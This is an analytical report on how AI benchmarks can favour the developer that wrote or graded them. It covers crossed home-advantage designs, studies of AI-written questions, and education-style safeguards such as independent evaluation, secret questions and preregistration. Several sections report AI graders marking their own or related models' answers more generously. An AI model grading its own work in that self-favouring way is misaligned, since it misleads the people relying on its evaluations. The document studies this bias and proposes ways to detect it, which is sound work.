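The comparison covers one model per developer on one well-known benchmark, and it leaves out the scores that developers publish for their rivals. The benchmark's questions were public before any of these models came out, so developers know that others can repeat the test. More importantly, Epoch AI checked only whether developers had reported their scores correctly on a given set of questions. A developer's own benchmark could pass that check and still favour its model, because anyone who ran the same questions in the same harness would get the same biased result. A school can likewise report its exam marks honestly after setting an exam that suits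 its pupils.

For the second check, Ho and colleagues asked whether models look more capable on benchmarks that developers care about. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight developers had publicly reported a score on it. From benchmarks created since 2024, they took nine optimized-for benchmarks and ten others, and estimated every model's capability from each set. The estimates from the optimized-for set were 0.12 units higher on average. When they repeatedly divided the benchmarks at random, gaps of this size were common, with *p*-values between 0.10 and 0.37, so chance could explain the difference.

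If the difference of 0.12 units is real, it equals only two to three months of progress at the rate of 0.55 units a year, but it is nearly as large as GPT-5's lead of 0.14 units over o3. The top ten models were all within about 0.2 units of each other. The effect on a score depends on the benchmark's slope, α. An extra 0.12 units would raise a model's score from 50 to 53 per cent with a slope of 1, and from 50 to 59 per cent with a slope of 3.

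Google DeepMind paid for this study, and two of its researchers co-wrote it. By Wolf's funding rule, it is partly a developer's study of whether developers' scores are inflated. Ho and colleagues have published their code, so others can check the calculation.

Their comparison also has little to do with who built a benchmark. They count a company as having "optimized" for a benchmark if it reported a score on it, and most of the nine benchmarks came from outside the eight developers. The nine do include SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released, and FrontierMath, which it paid for. But Ho and colleagues averaged over all the models, including those of OpenAI's rivals, which would hide an advantage that only OpenAI had. If OpenAI's models made up a fifth of those tested and had an advantage of 0.5 units, nearly a year's progress, on one of the nine benchmarks, the average would rise by only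 about 0.5 × 1/5 × 1/9 = 0.01 units.

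## Can the advantage of the benchmark's author be measured?

To find out whether companies gain from writing their own benchmarks, researchers can test every developer's model on every developer's benchmark. Nießl and colleagues did something similar when they tested computational methods under each other's designs. Researchers can then measure the home advantage, the extra score a model gets on its own developer's benchmark beyond what its general ability and the benchmark's difficulty predict.

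### Three models on three benchmarks

In this crossed design, each score is the sum of four parts:

*score = model's ability + benchmark's easiness + home advantage + noise.*

The home advantage applies only when the same company made the model and the benchmark. Noise covers luck and anything else that makes a particular model do better or worse on a particular benchmark.

Suppose companies A, B and C each have a model and a benchmark, with these invented scores:

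| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 66 (own) | 62 | 58 |
| Benchmark B | 50 | 58 (own) | 48 |
| Benchmark C | 65 | 67 | 69 (own) |

Each company can truthfully announce that its model came first on its own benchmark. The three scores that models got on their own company's benchmark average 64.3, and the other six average 58.3, a difference of 6 points. Differences in how able the models are or how hard the benchmarks are can't explain this, because each model and each benchmark contributes one score to the first average and two to the second. If we subtract the 6 points from the own-benchmark scores, model B leads on all three benchmarks, 2 points ahead of model A and 4 ahead of model C.

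A plain average over the three benchmarks also puts the models in the right order, because each of them has one home benchmark. But the average would be unfair to a company that had not built a benchmark. If company D had a model as good as B's, that model would score 62, 52 and 67, an average of 60.3. Model A also averages 60.3, although it is 2 points worse than D's model.

One benchmark cannot separate home advantage from ability. On benchmark A, model A leads model B by 4 points. It could be 4 points better with no home advantage, or 2 points worse with a home advantage of 6. Testing more rivals on benchmark A would not help, because each rival's ability is also unknown. Testing both models on benchmark B does help, if both companies have the same home advantage. Model A trails model B by 8 points on that benchmark. If *d* is model A's true lead and *h* is the home advantage, then *d*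 + *h* = 4 and *d* − *h* = −8, which gives *h* = 6 and *d* = −2. An independent benchmark of the same skills would also work, because model A's lead on it would be *d*.

Real scores would not fit the formula perfectly, as the invented ones do. If *n* companies each supply one model and one benchmark, and the noise in each score is independent with a standard error of σ, the estimated home advantage has a standard error of σ/√(*n* − 1). With σ at 3.5 points, as for the 200-task benchmark described earlier, three companies give a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a home advantage of 6 points would be barely distinguishable from noise and one of 3 would not. Longer benchmarks reduce the noise due to luck, but not the noise due to models' different strengths. The calculation also fails near the top of the scale, since a model that already scores 97 per cent cannot gain another 6 points.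 The S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used would account for this limit.

A more serious difficulty is that the estimate includes any real specialised strength. Suppose company A cares most about programming, so it trains its model heavily on it and builds a programming benchmark. The model will do better on that benchmark than its general ability predicts, even if the benchmark is fair. Researchers could separate the two effects with an independent programming test. If the model beats its prediction by 6 points on the company's benchmark and by 4 on the independent one, about 4 points are programming skill that carries over and about 2 are specific to the company's benchmark.

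The home advantage is also a net figure. A developer may gain points by training on the test task and lose them by discarding the questions its own model answers correctly. An estimate near zero could mean that neither happened or that the two effects cancelled out.

### When AI models write the questions

Researchers can run a small version of this experiment without any company's help by asking several AI models to write questions and then testing each model on every question.

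*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) measures this advantage with questions about software versions. A program often needs a version of another package within a certain range, and the model has to decide whether a given version falls within it. Under the rules of Cargo, the package manager for the Rust programming language, version 1.0.5 does not satisfy ">1", because ">1" means 2.0.0 or later. Existing software can work out the right answers, so the results do not depend on anyone's judgement. A Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model each supplied 60 questions, and another 60 came from official test suites.

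| Accuracy (%) | Own family's questions | Other families' questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.0 | 86.9 | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 84.4 | 81.7 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4 | 74.7 | +4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4 | 74.4 | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 72.2 | +8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0 | 83.9 | −13.9 |

Chen and Liu found no statistically significant advantage for any model on its own family's questions, and Gemini did significantly worse on its own. But these differences also depend on how hard each family's questions were. If Gemini wrote the hardest questions, every model would lose points on them, which would make Gemini's difference negative and the others' positive, as in the table. Averaging within each family and then across the three families cancels the effect of difficulty. The family averages are +2.9, +7.7 and −13.9, so the home advantage is about −1 point. With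 only 60 questions from each family, the margin of error could be as much as 7 points either way.

A larger benchmark showed a similar average advantage, but with some striking exceptions. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had models from many families write tasks in which an agent has to use outside software, such as databases and file stores. They used fixed rules to check whether an agent had produced the required results, and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all three attempts. Of the 24 models tested on 750 tasks, 17 belonged to families that had written some of the tasks. On average, these 17 scored only 0.5 points higher on their own family's tasks than on the rest.

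| Tasks solved (%) | Own family's tasks | Other tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2 | 24.0 | +28.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 71.9 | 46.4 | +25.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 41.8 | −18.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 24.0 | 43.0 | −19.0 |

Six of the 17 were Qwen models, so that family has a lot of weight in the average. Counting each of the ten families once raises the average to about 2 points, but the families differ so much that its standard error is about 5. These results are compatible with a home advantage of 6 points, as in the invented example.

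Chance is unlikely to explain GLM 5.1's gain of 25.5 points. Its scores imply that its family wrote about 115 of the 750 tasks, enough to limit chance error to a few points. However, the GLM family may have written easy tasks that other models also solved more often than usual. Comparing a model's score on its own family's tasks with its score on the rest does not separate easy tasks from tasks that suit the model.

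Kamiński and colleagues also recalculated the ranking without each model's own-family tasks. GLM 5.1 fell from 50.3 to 46.4 per cent and from second place to third, while the rest of the order barely changed. The ranking can therefore mislead readers about one model even when the average bias is close to zero.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *PolicyLLM* that models could be at an advantage or a disadvantage on questions they had written. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen 3 each wrote questions about Chinese and American government policy. Seven models answered these questions and a mixed set with questions from all three writers.

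| Accuracy (%) | Mixed set | Claude's questions | GPT's questions | Qwen's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84 | 69 | 49 | 89 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 71 | 82 | 85 |
| Qwen 3 | 89 | 86 | 88 | 92 |
| Claude 4 Haiku | 60 | 47 | 81 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66 | 59 | 74 | 85 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 83 | 81 | 85 | 90 |
| Llama 4 | 82 | 84 | 88 | 89 |

GPT-4o scored 7 points higher on its own questions than on the mixed set, Qwen 3 scored 3 points higher, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 15 points lower. These differences, which Bao and colleagues treat as biases, don't measure a model's advantage on its own questions, because they also depend on how hard those questions are. Qwen 3's questions were the easiest for all seven models. Qwen 3 gained 3 points on them, while the other six models gained between 5 and 26.

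For the three models that wrote questions, the crossed calculation gives an average score of 81 per cent on their own questions and 78 per cent on others, a home advantage of 3 points. But the scores fit the formula so badly that the standard error is about 9 points. For instance, Claude 4 Sonnet got only 49 per cent on GPT-4o's questions, while the smaller Claude 4 Haiku got 81 per cent. Bao and colleagues are still right that the choice of question-writer can change a ranking a great deal, so using several writers is safer than using one.

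### Writing and grading compared

The answers in these three experiments could be marked against a key or fixed rules. Translations have no single right answer, and AI models can both write the texts to be translated and grade the translations. *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three then translated every text into English, and each model graded the translations of the texts it had written.

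Xu and colleagues turned the grades into ranks from 1 (best) to 3 and calculated

*self-bias = model's average rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the others' benchmarks.*

A negative number means that the model did better on its own benchmark. Subtracting its rank on the other benchmarks removes the effect of the model's ability. Easy texts and generous graders don't affect the result, because the three ranks always average 2. Averaging over the three models gives the same calculation as in the invented example.

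| Self-bias in ranks, into English | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes and grades | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 | −0.37 |
| Model only writes | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Model only grades | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 | −0.35 |

When a model both wrote the test and graded the answers, the results favoured that model in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Gemini on Kurdish, where the bias was almost exactly zero. Each model's figure partly reflects the other models' biases, because a benchmark that favours the model that wrote it lowers the others' standing. Even an unbiased model would therefore appear to favour itself slightly.

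For the "only writes" row, Xu and colleagues graded the translations with MetricX, Google's automatic measure of translation quality. If MetricX is biased towards Gemini, the bias applies to all three models' texts, so the subtraction removes most of it. For the "only grades" row, they used texts written by people.

Xu and colleagues conclude that writing and grading together produce a larger bias than either alone. This held for Claude, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more self-bias when they only graded than when they did both. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the texts differed, but grading seems to have been the larger source of bias.

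The bias in writing partly came from the models' weak command of the languages. Each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even on different topics. About 22 per cent of Gemini's texts kept repeating the same phrase. Xu and colleagues found that Gemini's self-bias was −0.25 on its most varied texts and −0.40 on its most repetitive ones. The difference was much smaller for the other two models.

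Models also seem to have chosen texts that they could translate. In the main experiment, each model wrote a reference translation along with the text. When it wrote only the text, the translations had more errors, especially for Gemini's texts in Bemba, where the error score rose from 2.73 to 8.49. All three models still favoured themselves when they wrote no reference translation, so this choice of texts cannot explain the whole bias.

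For translation out of English, the self-bias averaged about zero. The models write English in fairly similar ways, so a text is less likely to favor the model that wrote it. Most developers' benchmarks are in English or in programming languages that models know well, so the results for Bemba probably overstate the bias from AI-written questions in those benchmarks.

A benchmark biased towards its author can still rank other models consistently. The three graders all ranked Gemma first, Mistral second and Qwen third in Bemba, with similar average ranks. But these models were fairly easy to tell apart, and three benchmarks could produce the same wrong order.

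### How to tell self-preference from a generous grader

An AI grader may give its own answers high marks because they are good, because it marks all answers leniently or because it favours its own. Teja, Khan and colleagues separated these explanations in *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), which tested 11 models that anyone can download. The models answered questions about pictures, and each model graded all the answers against a reference. This gave 121 average marks, including 11 that models gave their own answers.

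To remove quality and strictness, Teja and colleagues calculated

*self-preference = mark for own answers − model's average mark from all graders − grader's average mark for all models + overall average.*

Suppose the average score across all graders and all answers is 56 per cent, and a model gives its own answers 70 per cent. All graders together give those answers 60 per cent on average, so the answers are better than average. The model gives everybody's answers 64 per cent on average, so it is also a generous grader. Together, these two effects predict a score of 60 + 64 − 56 = 68 per cent, so the model's self-preference is 2 points.

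The strictest grader accepted 40 per cent of all answers and the most generous 72 per cent, a wider gap than the difference in ability between the best and worst models. After the subtraction, all 11 models still favoured their own answers, by an average of 2.6 points. If each model were equally likely to favour or penalise its own answers, the chance of all 11 favouring them would be 1 in 2,048.

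The average depends heavily on one model. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest in the study, gained 12.9 points from grading itself, while the other ten gained about 1.6 on average, and Ministral 3 only 0.5. The method also slightly understates the effect, because the averages it subtracts include the model's mark for itself. Correcting for this raises the average gain from 2.6 points to about 2.9.

In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), one AI grader clearly favoured its own work and another barely did. Nine models worked on 178 requests that scientists had sent to K-Dense Web, an online AI service. GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8 Max graded the work from 0 to 10 without being told which model had done it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were also among the nine models being graded.

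GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own work by 0.83 points, once its strictness as a grader is taken into account. It marked the other eight models about 1.03 points lower than the other two graders did, but marked itself only 0.20 points lower, giving its own work 7.90 against their average of 8.1. By the same measure, Grok 4.5 favoured its own work by 0.11 points.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score across all three graders, at 8.04, and Claude Opus 5 was second at 7.62, but Grok and Qwen each ranked Claude first.

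| Average mark out of 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol's work | Claude Opus 5's work |
|---|---|---|
| Graded by GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Graded by Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Graded by Qwen3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |

Brueckner and colleagues point out that the self-preference of 0.83 is about twice the lead of 0.42, but GPT-5.6 Sol supplied only one of the three marks, so its self-preference raised its average by about 0.28 points. Without that, it would still be in first place. It also marked Claude 1.8 points lower than the other graders did, which accounts for the rest of the lead. The low mark could be a bias against a close rival or a real disagreement about quality. Measuring only self-preference can miss such an effect.

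GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, second of the nine, while the other two graders ranked it fourth. This may again be a real disagreement. If graders do favour related models, a developer cannot avoid the problem by grading with an older or smaller model of its own.

### When all the graders share the same taste

Teja's and Brueckner's teams treated the average of several AI graders as a measure of quality. If all the graders overrate long answers, for example, a model that writes long answers will look better than it is, and comparing the graders with one another won't reveal the bias.

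Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore used human marks as the standard. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three people marked each answer, and the same nine models graded all the answers. Leaving out the terms for related models and for different aspects of quality, their equation is

*AI mark = grader's strictness + β × human mark + γ + error,*

where γ counts only for the grader's own answers, and β shows how closely the grader's marks follow the human ones. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and strictness is zero, two answers with a human mark of 0.5 should get 0.40 from the grader if another model wrote the answer, and 0.65 if the grader did.

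Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two other Claude models showed almost no such preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured answers from related models.

The human marks may also be unreliable. All three people agreed 81 per cent of the time, but most answers were good, so much of that agreement could have happened by chance. A measure that allows for this averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the marks don't capture all of an answer's quality, the equation can count the unmeasured part as self-preference when a grader's own answers are better than average. Matching pupils on an unreliable pretest causes a similar error.

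Some benchmarks spread the grading over several models. In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play criminals in a text simulation and used four AI graders to judge whether each action would work. For the success of individual actions, they report the median of the four graders' results, so one grader with an extreme preference cannot move the result far. But two of the four graders were Doubao models, and Doubao 1.6 was also a competitor. They relied on Doubao 1.6 alone to measure the share of whole crimes that succeeded. To measure unnecessary violence, they applied fixed rules to what the models wrote instead of using graders.

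### From AI authors to company staff

The results on AI graders apply directly to a company that uses its own model to mark a benchmark, as Google did with Gemini in FACTS. If a self-preference of about 3 points is typical, it would not overturn a 7-point lead like Gemini 3 Pro's over GPT-5 on the FACTS Leaderboard, but it could easily decide the order of two models a point apart. The size of the preference will vary with the task, the grader and how much judgement the marking requires.

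The results on AI-written questions are a poorer guide to questions written by a company's staff. People don't share a model's habits of phrasing, so one source of bias in the translation experiment may be absent. But staff, unlike a model writing questions, know which skills the company has been training and may think those are the ones worth testing. They can also train the model on similar tasks before the launch, try several versions and adjust the harness.

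None of the question-writing experiments let a model prepare for its own questions, the way a special class can prepare pupils for its evaluators' test. The near-zero average in SemVerBench therefore shows only that writing a question by itself gives a model little advantage in answering it. A company could still have a large advantage on its own benchmark, even with the same kind of questions and the same objective marking.

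Measuring that advantage would require the full crossed design with real companies' benchmarks. Results from launch announcements can't simply be combined for this, because companies test different versions of their rivals' models, months apart and with different harnesses. An outside group would have to run the same versions on every benchmark. Ideally, it would use models released before any of the benchmarks became public, since rivals can train for a benchmark once they have seen it. It would also need access to the questions companies keep private.

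Such a study could measure the average home advantage across companies more precisely than that of any one company. With six companies and benchmarks of 200 tasks, the average would have a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone. A company with one benchmark has only one own-benchmark score, with a standard error of 3.5 points. OpenAI would be easier to assess because it has ten benchmarks. If each had 200 tasks and the errors were independent, its average own-benchmark score would have a standard error of about 1.1 points.

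## Which safeguards from education carry over to AI benchmarks?

Education bodies have spent years trying to stop developers from making their own programmes look better than they are. AI testers have begun to copy several of these bodies' methods, but some work less well on models than on pupils.

### Evaluators whom the developer does not choose

England's Education Endowment Foundation separates the people who run a programme from the people who measure its effect. It appoints an evaluator for every project from a panel of 25 organisations, including Durham University, RAND and Ipsos. Its *Evaluators Guide* (2025) describes the selection process. The foundation picks a programme and invites panel members to bid. At least two staff members score the short first applications against published criteria, then score full proposals and budgets from the shortlisted teams. The foundation pays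 the winner. It publishes every report in full, "no matter what the outcomes", according to its *Process and people*.

The programme's developers still help to plan the trial, usually recruit the schools and comment on the draft report. But they can't hire a sympathetic evaluator or shelve a bad result by calling it a "pilot". Independent evaluation doesn't prevent self-selection unless the evaluator also assigns the programme at random, and it doesn't guarantee that a result will hold up elsewhere. For example, IPEELL's effect of 0.76 SD came from an independently evaluated trial.

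Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, is a self-appointed evaluator. Its founders started it as a side project in 2023, after one of them, who was building a legal research assistant, found that almost nobody was comparing models independently. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview, they said they run every test themselves because developers prompt their models differently. They recalled, for example, that Google had put 32 worked examples per topic into its prompts to get Gemini 1.0 Ultra past GPT-4 on MMLU.

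Businesses pay Artificial Analysis for reports, and AI companies pay it for private tests. Its founders say nobody pays for a place in the public ranking. But some of the ranked companies may be customers, and a company that buys a private test can keep a poor result private.

Developers sometimes give Artificial Analysis private access to a model, and that version could be better than the one on sale. Artificial Analysis therefore repeats its tests as an ordinary customer, using accounts that developers cannot recognise, though it can do this only after the model goes on sale. According to the founders, no developer has objected, because each wants to be sure that its rivals can't cheat.

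According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the non-profit relies mainly on donations, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. But it has done work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it holds some shares in AI and chip companies. In choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial control over what it publishes.

Government testers may get the deepest access. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and renegotiated them. Developers may hand over versions with their safeguards weakened or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation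 signed frontier AI national security testing*. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by the time of the May agreements, but taking part is voluntary. The agreements are about national security. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of how well the model Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks, which does little to help someone choose a model for office work.

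An independent tester can also run a test that a developer wrote. Artificial Analysis runs OpenAI's GDPval tasks in its own harness, with up to 100 turns per task and Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. OpenAI chose the tasks but doesn't control the harness or the grading. Artificial Analysis says it checked whether Gemini favours its own work and found no sign that it does. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a cyber-defence index built from open benchmarks and benchmarks contributed by its partners. One partner, NVIDIA, makes AI models as well as chips. If the index ranks NVIDIA's models using NVIDIA's test, NVIDIA still has the advantage of being evaluated on its own test, even though Artificial Analysis runs it.

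### Tests that nobody can rehearse

Exam boards keep their questions secret so that teachers cannot drill pupils on them. AI developers can train models on test questions by accident, because the training text may include published benchmarks. The Stanford-led paper *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones.

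One recommendation is to keep a benchmark's content private and its design public. The content is the questions, the answers and the scoring method. The design is what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does so. This follows the example of the SAT, the American college entrance test, whose makers keep the questions in current use secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

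Secrecy can also make developers prepare more broadly. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model by Ederer and others in which a worker knows that one of two tasks will count for more, but not which one, and so has to put effort into both. A teacher who doesn't know which topics will be tested has the same reason to cover the whole syllabus.

Benchmark questions are harder to keep secret than exam questions. A pupil remembers little of an exam, but anyone testing a commercial model has to send every question to the developer's computers, where the developer could store it. Truong and colleagues therefore want testers to keep replacing questions.

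It is less clear that the scoring rule should be secret. Truong and colleagues list it as private content in one place and call for open scoring criteria in another. Publishing at least the main rule seems better. Readers of the FACTS Leaderboard could tell that its scoring rule rewarded guessing, and that Gemini 3 Pro gained from this, only because Google had published the rule.

When a developer writes the test, secrecy keeps out only its rivals, unless the developer also hides the questions from its own model team.

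Outside companies that run private benchmarks can also have conflicts of interest. Scale AI keeps the questions for its SEAL rankings secret, but it also sells training data to companies whose models it ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, an ICLR blog post, warns that such a firm has a reason to write tests that suit its customers. Even an honest firm may use the same experts to write training answers and to judge models, so its customers' models learn the judges' preferences.

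The post includes a simulation of this second problem. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played the staff of a data company and wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one model on each set of answers and had both "companies" judge the two models' responses to about 800 new requests. The model trained on GPT-4o's answers won 51 per cent of the comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 39 per cent when Claude judged. That is a large difference, given that no questions were leaked and nobody meant to cheat. The effect could be smaller at a real company, because AI graders tend to rate writing similar to their own more highly, and a firm's human experts may agree with one another less.

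The post suggests that private testers publish their financial interests. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a technical check. Before testing, the benchmark's makers publish a hash of each question and answer, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one letter does. When they later release some of the questions, anyone can recompute the codes and confirm that nobody altered those questions after seeing the scores. The codes can't show whether the questions were fair.

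### Registration in advance

Suppose a programme has no effect, and its evaluators measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the evaluators report only an outcome with a false positive, the programme will seem to work. Registration prevents this by recording the main outcome and the method of analysis, with a date, before anyone has the results.

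The Education Endowment Foundation requires its evaluators to register their trials and publishes the plan for each one on its website, where every later version stays visible. A detailed analysis plan follows about three months after the lottery and before the analysis starts. Evaluators need the foundation's agreement to change either plan. These rules stop evaluators from choosing the most flattering result afterwards, but they don't correct an over-aligned test.

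A developer that wanted to register a benchmark would have to fix more than an education evaluator does.

| What to fix | What the developer could otherwise do after seeing scores |
|---|---|
| Tasks and scoring rule | Drop tasks its model failed, or change how refusals and crashes count |
| Harness | Improve the prompts and tools for its own model only |
| Rivals | Leave out the strongest competitor, or run an old version of it |
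| Versions of its own model | Enter the best of ten |
| Grader | Pick the AI grader that puts its model first |

The plan would also have to state how many times each model runs.

Registering the plan for an education trial is a safeguard partly because the pupils have not yet taken the final test, so nobody can know the results. An AI developer, however, could privately run a finished model on a benchmark as often as it likes, find that the model wins, and then register the plan it has just tried out. To rule this out, the developer would have to register the rules before the tasks exist, or let an outside group write the final tasks and keep them secret until the model versions are fixed. The developer should also have to report every benchmark it registers, because otherwise it could register ten and publish only the three its model won.

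Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) provide a partial example in *IB²*, the Iterate Business Intelligence Benchmark, named after their employer, Iterate.ai. They tested 11 AI systems on 128 office tasks, such as reading spreadsheets and querying databases. They locked the tasks and answers before testing and put a hash of the locked files in each test plan. They also decided whether to repeat a failed run without seeing whether its answers were right. Four of the seven groups of tasks turned out to be too easy to separate the best systems, but the researchers kept the weights they had registered because changing them after seeing the results would have spoiled the comparison.

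Stenstrom and colleagues ran one downloadable model through three hosting companies, and it scored 26.1, 62.3 and 68.3 out of 100. The first company accepted only four images at a time, although some tasks needed 13, and the second cut off long answers. They acknowledge that they found these limits only in hindsight. They completed their list of technical requirements in August 2026, after the first two runs, and then used the third company, which met them all. Replacing those runs was reasonable, but a developer could use the same freedom to rerun its own model after a bad score and leave its rivals' bad scores in place. A developer that registers its harness should therefore also register the hosting company and the conditions that would justify a new run.

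### Saying who has an interest

Iterate.ai sells AI systems to businesses, and some of the 11 systems in its ranking belong to competitors. Stenstrom and colleagues disclose this and say that the company paid for the study, including $245.99 to run the models, and that no vendor gave them free or discounted access. They left Iterate's own products out of the ranking.

Because Iterate left its own products out, it cannot use these results to claim a win over its competitors. But Stenstrom and colleagues say that this does not remove the bias. Iterate built the benchmark to check its own products before release, so the tasks may reflect what those products do, which could favor competitors with similar designs over those with different ones. Readers can't check this because the tasks are private. The vendors might have spotted a problem with how Iterate ran their systems, but they had no chance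 to reply before publication. Heres and colleagues wanted drug companies to ask the competitor how to use its product, and Iterate's process falls short of that.

Disclosure gives readers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't change the scores or show how much to subtract. In education, readers can at least start from the estimate by Wolf and colleagues that effects are 1.7 times as large in developers' studies as in independent ones, but they have no comparable average for AI benchmarks.

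A developer that pays for a test can also delay disclosure of its funding. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the organisation needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI had paid for the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an Epoch AI employee wrote that "we should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell them. Test makers need to secure the right to disclose their funding before they sign a contract, because afterwards the payer can refuse.

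### Combining many benchmarks

A reader who distrusts each developer's benchmark might average many of them. Artificial Analysis's main index had nine parts in its autumn 2026 version, some built by Artificial Analysis and some by others. Epoch AI's index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. If a developer's own benchmark inflates its model's score by 6 points, and that benchmark is one of nine with equal weight, the model's average rises by only 0.7 points.

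This protection weakens when an index contains several versions of the same test. Suppose company A's model leads a rival by 6 points on A's benchmark and trails by 2 points on each of four others. Its average lead is (6 − 8)/5 = −0.4 points, so the rival wins. If A then publishes two close variants of its benchmark, with the same 6-point lead on each, the average becomes (18 − 8)/7 = +1.4 points, and A's model wins even though nobody has learned anything new about either model.

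Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured how far copies of a benchmark move models in a ranking. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 versions of models on 148 benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks in turn, they added four exact copies and ranked the models again. Models moved by an average of 5.9 places when ranked by a plain average of standardised scores, and by 1.95 places when Lin and Lin adjusted for the benchmarks' difficulty but still weighted them equally.

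They reduced this to 0.63 places by giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. A language model compares the descriptions and gives each pair a similarity from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, a benchmark's weight is

*weight = 1 / (1 + sum of its similarities to all the others).*

Three identical benchmarks each get a weight of one third, so together they count as one, and the rival in the example above would win again. Two benchmarks with a similarity of 0.5 each get a weight of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, so together they count as about 1.33 benchmarks. It makes sense for them to count as more than one, because a related test with new questions adds some information.

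This weighting can backfire when developers report different benchmarks. If an index lists a benchmark and four copies of it, each gets a fifth of the weight intended for that skill, so the skill counts only a fifth as much as it should for a model with a score only on the original. When only a quarter of the models had scores on the copies, the weighted ranking moved slightly more than the unweighted one, by 0.76 places compared with 0.68. Lin and Lin reduced the movement to 0.15 places by calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it has scores on.

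Even so, the method did not clearly improve predictions of how models would rank on other benchmarks. It also weights benchmarks by what they cover, regardless of who built them. OpenAI's ten benchmarks could each get nearly full weight if their subjects differed, even if all ten favoured OpenAI's models. An index maker could address this by excluding each model's scores on its own developer's benchmarks and adjusting for difficulty, so that leaving out an easy or hard test doesn't help or hurt a model. Neither step would recover scores that developers chose not to report.

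### What developers can test that others cannot

The simplest safeguard, ignoring every benchmark that a developer wrote or paid for, would discard a lot of useful evidence about AI. Evidence for ESSA applies a similar rule in education by excluding developers' tests. GDPval needed experienced professionals from many occupations to set tasks and judge the results. Epoch AI approached several possible funders for FrontierMath before OpenAI provided money and technical help. Developers also see where their models fail in everyday use, often before outsiders do, and they write tests for those failures anyway. Iterate's benchmark, for example, began as an internal check.

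In education, a narrow test can detect progress in fractions that a broad mathematics test misses. Similarly, an AI developer may be the first to need a test of a new skill. If outsiders had to wait until an independent body could afford one, they would have no measure of that skill in the meantime.

Under most of the safeguards above, a developer can still pay for a test and write much of it. The most useful safeguard is probably to have someone else run and mark the test, as Artificial Analysis does with GDPval, because this removes the developer's control over the harness and the grader with little effort. Disclosure takes even less effort. Equal task training and the crossed design would show more, but the first needs models that outsiders can retrain, and the second needs private questions from several companies.

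Keeping some questions from the developer is harder to do well. OpenAI owns the 300 FrontierMath problems it commissioned and can see the solutions to all but 50 that Epoch AI set aside. If a model could solve about half of the problems in each set, luck alone could produce a gap of up to 15 percentage points between its scores on the 250 problems and the 50. Comparing the scores could therefore reveal that a model had memorised the solutions, but not that it had a modest advantage. OpenAI also receives the text of the 50 problems, so it can train on similar mathematics.

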